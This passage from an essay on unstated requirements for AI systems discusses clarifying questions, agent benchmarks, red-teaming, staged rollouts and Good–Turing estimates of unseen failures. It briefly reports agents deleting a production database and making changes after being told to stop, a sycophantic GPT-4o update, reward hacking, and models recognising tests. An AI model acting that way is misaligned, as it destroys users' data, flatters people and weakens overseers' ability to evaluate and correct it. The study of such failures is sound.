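| What Alice wants | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intact vase on the robot's route | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| An intact toy train that is moving around a track | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A fresh battery for the train, though she didn't ask for one | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
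| An intact vase far from her own route | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails if the robot knows where she started |

The robot with the simplest penalty broke the train to keep it in the same place. Both penalties also discouraged using up a battery, so the robot let the train stop. A penalty cannot distinguish a side effect that people would welcome from one they would hate. The method that kept Alice's robot off the lava has a similar drawback, because it also kept the robot away from the pot of gold.

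Relative reachability also treats doing nothing as the harmless alternative. In a hospital, a robot that stops in a doorway may hold a fire door open or delay blood that a patient is waiting for.

In principle, a penalty for irreversible effects could prevent the bedside announcement, because nobody can make a visitor forget what they heard. But the robot would have to keep track of what visitors know, and its developers would probably build that in only if they had already thought about privacy.

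### When a question is worth asking

A system that can reach a person has another option. It should ask when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that its best guess is wrong, L is the loss if it acts on a wrong guess, and c is the cost of asking. This is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. It assumes that the answer will settle the matter.

Suppose a nurse takes half a minute to answer a message from the robot, and dealing with a breach of a patient's privacy takes ten hours of staff time, leaving aside the harm to the patient. Then c is 0.5 minutes and L is 600 minutes, so the robot should ask whenever p is greater than 1 in 1,200. If it thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it should not name the medication aloud, the expected loss is 6 minutes, twelve times as long as the nurse takes to answer. If the parcel contains printer paper and a wrong guess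 would waste one minute, the same 1 percent chance gives an expected loss of 0.01 minutes, so the robot should not ask.

But the robot has to use its own estimate of p. If its developers thought only about parcels, it may have no reason to suspect that an announcement could be wrong. Its estimate of p is then zero, and so is p × L, however large the loss, so the robot never asks, even if every nurse on the ward would have told it to keep quiet. An estimate of L can be wrong too. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test environment, where a mistake would have done little harm.

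Even a system that is uncertain may ask a useless question. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that models tend to ask safe, generic questions unless something rewards them for reducing their uncertainty. Frequent questions also become less useful, because a nurse who gets forty messages a day may start approving them unread. The robot could send fewer messages by asking once whether it may ever name medication in a shared room, instead of at every delivery.

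### Do models notice what is missing?

Coding agents have often failed to notice gaps in their instructions. For *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model write vaguer versions of 500 fully described, real software problems. A simulated user with the full description could answer questions. Agents made to ask performed up to 74 percent better on the vague versions than agents that could not ask. When made to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 performed 89 percent as well as it did with full descriptions.

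Without encouragement, the agents almost never asked questions. The researchers then gave each agent a mix of complete and vague descriptions and varied how strongly they encouraged it to ask. In the mildest wording, they told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, and in the strongest, that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Vague tasks where it failed to ask (mild → strong) | Complete tasks where it asked needlessly (mild → strong) |
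|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% → 18% | 8% → 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% → 10% | 0% → 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% → 6% | 46% → 93% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% → 94% | 30% → 4% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |

Stronger encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything, which suggests that it could not tell the two kinds of task apart. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they could not find, so they needed fewer questions than Qwen. All these models are now old, and the simulated user was probably more patient than a real one.

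Newer agents still have trouble with one kind of gap. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and the others left the goal, context or constraints ambiguous or missing. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), for 20,160 runs in total.

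| Version of the task | Finished the work | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent without a goal gets stuck, so it has a reason to ask, but an agent that lacks a constraint can finish the job without meeting any obstacle. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of complete answers by substituting the results of runs with full instructions. The success rate would have risen by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the constraints were missing.

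The zero in the table partly reflects how Huang and colleagues graded the runs. They held agents to rules the agents had never been given, such as a ban on using a particular source of data, and even a thoughtful employee might not have guessed some of these. But such an employee might have asked before opening a file of credentials, and the agents seldom asked. How often they asked depended on the harness. Averaged over the incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6 percent of runs in one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three. A developer may therefore be able to get an agent to ask more often by changing the harness and keeping the same model.

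Training can help too. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone led models to ask about every request or ask vague questions. They rewarded a model both for asking when a request was ambiguous and for asking questions whose answers made the correct response more likely. But someone must label the ambiguous requests and supply the correct responses, so this training can teach a model to look for kinds of gaps that people already recognise. The hope is that the habit will carry over to other kinds.

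### Phone tasks with hidden requirements

An agent that cannot ask has to work out the missing requirement from what it can see. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested this with 205 simulated iPhone tasks. Each task looked simple but had a hidden requirement that the agent could discover by checking the phone's apps and settings.

| Kind of requirement | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
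| Unstated goals | 70 | "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment should still let emergency contacts through |
| Avoiding irreversible harm | 56 | Deleting old documents should spare active projects and files with no backup |
| Privacy and security | 46 | An email thread should lose its internal comments on pricing before it goes to a supplier |
| Accessibility | 33 | Setting up a video call for someone with poor sight should include larger text |

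One language model simulated the phone, and another checked the agent's actions and the phone's final state against a list of criteria. An agent passed a task only if it met every criterion. Of the 16 models in the original study, GPT-5.2 Pro did best, passing 48.3 percent of the tasks.

The best agent would not necessarily fail half of all everyday requests, because the benchmark's tasks were chosen to be hard. A language model drafted the tasks and revised them until a strong model failed. The researchers then kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one other passed. Suppose an agent fails 50 of 1,000 ordinary requests. If a benchmark keeps only the 100 requests on which leading models disagree, and these include all 50 failures, the agent's pass rate drops from 95 to 50 percent. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models and studying their mistakes than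 for estimating how often they fail in everyday use.

Newer models have not steadily improved. Claude Opus 4.6 leads a later leaderboard, Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence*, with 53.2 percent. The newer Opus 4.7 scored 45.9 percent and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 43.9 percent, each at its better setting. The margins of error are nearly seven points, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The leaderboard has no scores for the GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 models.

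Many failures happened because agents acted before exploring their environment. In one task, a user wanted to free up space by deleting old interview recordings. Four were past their 90-day limit, but unfinished reminders still referred to two of them. Gemini 3 Flash, which scored only 30.2 percent overall, checked the reminders and deleted only the two that no reminder mentioned. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 went by date alone and deleted all four.

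Some of the hidden requirements are debatable. In another task, a user wants to share a colleague's earphones so they can each listen to a podcast with one earbud. To pass, the agent must send the full sound to both sides and center the left–right balance, which is set far to the right. Two experts reviewed each task, but a real user might have chosen that balance because of weak hearing in one ear, and might want it restored afterwards. A careful assistant could have asked, but Sirdeshmukh and Wetter did not allow questions because many assistants work in the background, where interruptions are unwelcome. They suggest measuring inference and asking as separate skills.

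### Looking for an implicit need

A user's question can also leave out what they want to know. Someone who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may want to know whether Lin Wei is free to talk. In *AURA*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that first estimates the gap between the literal question and the likely need, on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap below 0.2 allows no extra look-ups, and a gap of 0.6 allows up to three. The agent then checks facts it cannot see directly, such as whether Lin Wei is busy, before it answers.

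On 100 questions set in a simulated town, AURA scored 0.804 out of 1 for addressing the hidden need. An ordinary agent with the same tools scored 0.733, and a model without tools scored 0.223. A simpler version of AURA that used the gap estimate only to limit the number of look-ups scored 0.827, higher than the full system. The estimate was useful for deciding whether to look something up, but it did not predict how much looking would help, and questions with larger estimated gaps benefited less.

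Eight human raters were less impressed than the automated judge. They found no clear overall advantage for AURA over the ordinary agent and rated AURA's answers lower for factual accuracy. The answers were nearly twice as long, and the extra material included claims that the look-ups did not support. An agent that tries to meet unstated needs can thus make claims it hasn't checked, which breaks another requirement that users seldom state.

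The look-ups could also violate a requirement held by the person the user is asking about. In the simulated town, the agent could read other people's moods and unspoken goals. A user who asks where Lin Wei is might be glad to learn that she is upset, but Lin Wei might not want a stranger to know that.

### General guidance as a catch-all

Developers can also give a model general guidance for cases their specific rules don't cover. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies mainly on the models' judgement. It explains what values the company wants its models to have and why, and limits absolute prohibitions to a few extreme cases.

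The case for this approach resembles Hart's warning about defining "vehicle" too early. A model that understands why patients' dignity matters might infer that it should not name a drug in front of visitors, even if no rule covers the situation.

When a model works from principles, developers find it harder to predict what it will do. Two models, or two people, can apply the same principle differently and both have good reasons. After a failure, developers may be unable to tell whether the model ignored the guidance or interpreted it in a way they had not expected. Good values also do not help a model that overlooks the relevant fact, as Anthropic's shop agents did with the onion contract.

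Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, puts more weight on staying within limits. Under the code, models should fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft intends the code to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026), so there is no record yet of how well it works.

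Failing openly lets people see the problem and decide what to do. Lemkin had told Replit's agent to make no more changes. If the agent had stopped and reported that it could not continue without changing something, he would have lost some time but kept his database intact. Such reports would also show developers where their rules get in the way of the work.

But an unfinished task can do harm too. If a hospital robot is carrying blood that a patient in the isolation room urgently needs, but its instructions are to stay out of that room, stopping at the door is safe only if someone comes to collect the blood. People may also respond to frequent stops by loosening the rules or giving the system wider permissions, which removes some of the protection.

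An instruction to respect the rules also has no effect where nobody has written a rule. The bedside announcement broke no rule, so a robot that followed Microsoft's principle perfectly would still have made the announcement. At PocketOS, the principle would have helped only if the agent had treated the mismatched credentials as a limit. The agent treated them as a fault to repair, and none of the rules it quoted specified whether they were a fault or a limit.

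## Which method finds which kind of requirement, and how many remain?

A company with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on requirements engineering, red-teaming and staged rollouts. Each can reveal an unstated requirement only if it produces a situation where the requirement matters, and only if somebody then notices that the result is wrong:

chance of discovery = chance that the situation arises × chance that somebody then recognises the failure

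In requirements engineering, the situation that would reveal a requirement arises only on paper, so somebody has to imagine it. Red-teamers can create it, and a rollout may produce it without anyone having thought of it. But even when a rollout produces the situation often, the problem may go unrecognized. In the A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o, users met the flattery constantly, but it counted as success on the company's measures.

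Nobody has measured these chances. The ratings below are judgements drawn from the experiments and incidents on record.

| How the gap comes to light | Requirements engineering | Red-teaming | Staged rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant starts to vary | Possible: a visit shows how the new site differs, if someone knows what to look for | Possible: testers can create the condition once they suspect it | Likely if the condition is common at the pilot site, unlikely if it is rare or absent |
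| Two accepted requirements conflict | Likely for short lists of rules, less so for long ones | Likely: testers can force the conflict | Possible: a small pilot may leave enough slack to satisfy both |
| A proxy separates from its target | Possible: people can explain what a number leaves out, but not how others will adapt to it | Possible: testers can look for bad results that score well | Unlikely if the team monitors only the proxy, likely if people also read individual cases |
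| The system affects new people | Likely if analysts find those people and ask them | Unlikely unless they join the red team | Possible: the harm occurs, but they may have no way to report it |
| The system gains reach or permissions | Likely: the team can list what each permission allows | Likely: testers can try each one on a copy of the system | Possible, but the first failure may be irreversible |
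| Nobody has decided what they want | Possible: a question exposes the gap, but people may invent an answer | Possible: a test supplies a concrete case, but testers cannot decide it | Likely to supply real cases, which still need someone with authority |

Some ratings have better support than others. Researchers have written hundreds of thousands of requests that force two values into conflict, so there is little doubt that red-teamers can write them. The rating for rollouts and proxies depends heavily on evidence from GPT-4o, and the bottom row is based mostly on reasoning about who is entitled to decide.

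Using all three methods helps most when they overlook different requirements. If each finds half of the missing requirements independently, together they find 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. But if the same engineers write the interview questions, the red team's brief and the list of things to monitor, all three methods may find the same half. The hospital could reduce this risk by asking nurses to write the red team's brief and patients to suggest what to monitor.

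### Four failures and the cost of finding them

Before a failure, developers don't know which question would prevent it, even if that question is easy to identify afterward. A fair estimate of the effort needed to prevent the failure therefore has to include asking all the other questions they would have had just as much reason to ask.

An engineer might have spotted the school-bus conflict within minutes by comparing Waymo's two rules, but checking all 4,950 pairs in a list of 100 rules would take 825 hours at ten minutes each. Running every software update through simulated tests of each traffic law would probably have taken less work, and those tests would have covered stopped school buses even if no one suspected a fault.

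A hazard analysis of driving in heavy rain would almost certainly have listed deep water, and a few days of testing on a flooded track could then have shown that the car slowed without stopping. The rollout revealed the same fault on a flooded road, where the car was empty but could have been carrying a passenger.

A few people could have checked several hundred replies from OpenAI's sycophancy update for flattery in a day or two. OpenAI writes that the safety tests able to block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, so a conventional red team might have missed the flattery.

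Before the shop opened, a few colleagues could have spent an afternoon haggling with the shop agent over discounts. Asking Anthropic how large a discount the agent was allowed to give would have taken a minute.

Hindsight matters least for the sycophancy update, because OpenAI had already written the rule and some testers had felt uneasy. Discounts are also an obvious subject to consider for a shop, as are floods for a car. The school-bus conflict was much harder to foresee because it did no harm until an update changed a different part of the software.

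These cases fit the ratings in the table, but they cannot confirm them because they helped to shape them. All four are also failures that somebody eventually recognised. A better test would take people who had never heard of the failure in question, give them the documents that existed before release, and have them apply one method and list everything they would check. If the failure came 150th on a list of 200, the developers would probably not have reached it in time.

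### What researchers have compared

Systematic reviews compare elicitation techniques with each other, not with red-teaming or rollouts. *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) concluded that interviews, preferably structured ones, appeared to be among the most effective. *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques* (Dieste and Juristo, 2011) identified 564 publications but took data from only 26. It could not pool the results by meta-analysis, the standard statistical method for combining studies.

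Williams and colleagues came closest to comparing different methods on one system. They found that replayed conversations predicted changes in OpenAI's models better than difficult prompts did. The replayed conversations were also harder to recognise as tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 percent of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and a similar percentage of replayed ones.

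But the study mostly measured kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about. Across the releases it covered, Williams and colleagues knew of only one significant new kind in ChatGPT traffic, the calculator hacking, and one example is too few to show which method discovers more.

No published study appears to have used requirements engineering, red-teaming and a staged rollout on the same system and compared the unstated requirements each revealed. The overlap between their findings is therefore unknown, as is the cost of each method per requirement found. Companies seem to miss many requirements before release. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, cite a study by Lauesen and Vinter of 200 defect reports, drawn from 800 available a few months after a product's release. Missing requirements were the most common cause of the defects.

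### The chance that the next report is new

A company can estimate how often undiscovered requirements will come up, even though it cannot list them. Alan Turing worked out a method for this while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the method to software testing by treating kinds of program behaviour like species that a biologist is still discovering.

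The **Good–Turing estimate** is

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of events so far and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose the hospital has collected 400 reports of problems with its robot, and 20 kinds of problem appear only once. The chance that the next report describes a new kind is about 20/400, or 5 percent.

To see why, suppose someone has read all but one of the 400 reports. The remaining report would describe a new kind of problem only if none of the other 399 described the same kind. That is true of 20 reports, so a report left out at random would be new 5 percent of the time. The next report to arrive would follow 400 reports instead of 399, so its chance of being new is about the same.

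The estimate gives the share of future reports that will reveal a new kind of problem, not the number of kinds that remain. The 5 percent could consist of 50 undiscovered kinds that each account for one report in 1,000, or 5,000 that each account for one in 100,000. In either case, the hospital can expect about one new kind of problem in the next 20 reports, but in the second case new kinds would keep appearing for much longer.

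With 400 reports, the estimate is also rough. STADS cites a proof that its mean squared error is below 1/n, which puts the typical error below 5 percentage points. A firm guarantee is much weaker. By a formula in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the estimate and the true chance differ, with 95 percent confidence, by at most

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / n)

which is about 26 percentage points when n is 400. The hospital's true figure could be anywhere from zero to 31 percent by this standard.

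Developers usually check such an estimate repeatedly and stop testing when it seems low enough, which makes them more likely to stop too early by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derived an upper limit that stays valid however often developers check it. They tested it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. At the start, when any failure would have been new, about 15 percent of sessions contained one. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 percent.

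Progress was slow because many of the 538 kinds were rare. Someone also had to judge whether each session had failed. When Li and colleagues used a cheap, fallible grader to label most sessions, they needed only 896 reliable labels, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943.

### Why expansion breaks the estimate

Like the rule of three, Good–Turing assumes that future events will come from the same mix of situations as past ones, so 400 reports from day shifts provide no information about night shifts.

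Suppose u is the chance that a daytime report describes a new kind of problem, v is the same chance for a night-time report, and nights supply a share s of all reports. After the expansion, the overall chance is

(1 − s) × u + s × v

The hospital has estimated u at 5 percent but has no estimate of v, which could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If half of all reports now come from nights, the overall chance lies between 2.5 and 52.5 percent. If only 5 percent of reports do, it lies between 4.75 and 9.75 percent. A small expansion therefore limits how wrong the old estimate can be, even when v is unknown.

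Developers can use Li and colleagues' method to correct for a change in the mix if they know how large the change is. Suppose nights supplied 40 of the 400 reports but will supply half of future reports. If 8 of the 20 kinds seen once came from nights, the night-time estimate is 8/40, or 20 percent, and the daytime estimate is 12/360, or 3.3 percent. Weighted equally, they average 11.7 percent, more than twice the uncorrected 5 percent. The correction requires at least some night-time reports, because the night-time estimate is divided by their number.

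Even in an unchanged environment, a low estimate can mislead for several reasons. One is that kinds may be defined too broadly. If the hospital files every complaint from a ward under "patient unhappy", it will soon stop finding new kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows how much the definition matters, using data from motion sensors that people wore during everyday activities. The 1,533 short recordings covered 14 activities. Dividing these by sensor angle and movement intensity produced 78 observed combinations, many of them with little data. With a finer division, about 95 percent of recordings belonged to combinations with fewer than five examples. For unstated requirements, two reports should probably count as the same kind only if one new rule would deal with both.

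The estimate also includes only failures that somebody recognised. Thumbs-up ratings for flattering replies would add nothing to f₁, and neither would a bedside announcement logged as a successful delivery. A company that gave people no way to complain could get an estimate of zero.

Testers can also run out of ideas while faults remain. Anthropic noticed that its staff had lost interest in provoking the shop agent after many months, so it handed the agent to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found new ways to get free goods. The quiet period had not been evidence of safety. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), an estimate from security testing covers only what an attacker might discover with similar or fewer resources and similarly efficient tools. Similarly, a red team's findings cannot predict how often nurses will meet a new problem in ordinary use.

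Finally, the estimate counts a wrongly delivered box of paper and a fatal delay equally. Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can put an upper bound on the expected harm from unseen failures if a failure too rare to detect could do unlimited damage. Hazard analysis has to cover such failures, because it can be done before they have ever happened.

### A practical order of work

The table and the estimate suggest doing the cheapest and safest work first. For the hospital robot, it could go as follows.

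1. **Elicit.** Analysts visit the ward on different shifts, interview staff and patients, and work through possible harms. They record what people want, what the ward must be like for the robot to work, and which questions nobody has decided. Each undecided question gets a named person and a deadline.
2. **Probe.** Red-teamers use an empty ward, invented patients and harmless parcels. They try to break the listed requirements and make them conflict, then spend some of their time using the robot normally. A nurse reviews what happened, including deliveries that the robot recorded as successful.
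3. **Expand one condition at a time.** The robot starts in one corridor in daytime. The hospital then adds nights, visiting hours and access to supply cupboards separately, and gives each a small share of the deliveries at first.
4. **Re-estimate after each step.** The hospital counts reports from the new condition separately and calculates the chance of another new kind. It expands further only when the upper limit falls below a threshold that it chose beforehand.

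Elicitation comes before red-teaming because testers need to know what would count as a failure. Red-teaming comes before the rollout because a mistake in an empty ward harms nobody. Adding one condition at a time makes it easier to tell what caused a new problem. For example, if many new reports arrive after the first night shift, the cause is probably related to night work.

The hospital should keep the earlier conditions in place as it adds new ones, because some failures occur only when several conditions combine. Lutz and Mikulski found that some spacecraft anomalies had several triggers at once, and GPT-4o's flattery probably came from a combination of changes. A robot that has dealt safely with visitors and supply cupboards separately may still open a cupboard while a visitor's child is standing beside it.

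The team should also monitor routine periods as closely as critical ones. Of the 199 critical anomalies that Lutz and Mikulski analyzed, only 36 (18 percent) happened during critical phases such as launch or landing. A team that watched the robot closely only on its first night could miss most problems.

The threshold in the last step should depend on the harm that an unknown failure could do. While the robot carries paper, the hospital might accept a 10 percent chance that the next report will be new, but it might want a much lower chance before the robot carries blood. Reaching a low figure may take thousands of reports, which a single ward might never produce. The hospital would then have to limit the harm in other ways, such as by having a porter accompany urgent deliveries.

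The hospital also needs a new estimate after a repair, because the repair changes the system and may leave the requirement unmet, as happened with Waymo's school-bus update. It should repeat the tests that exposed the fault and start a new count. It should also report each surprise to the analysts, so that they can ask about it before the robot reaches the next ward.
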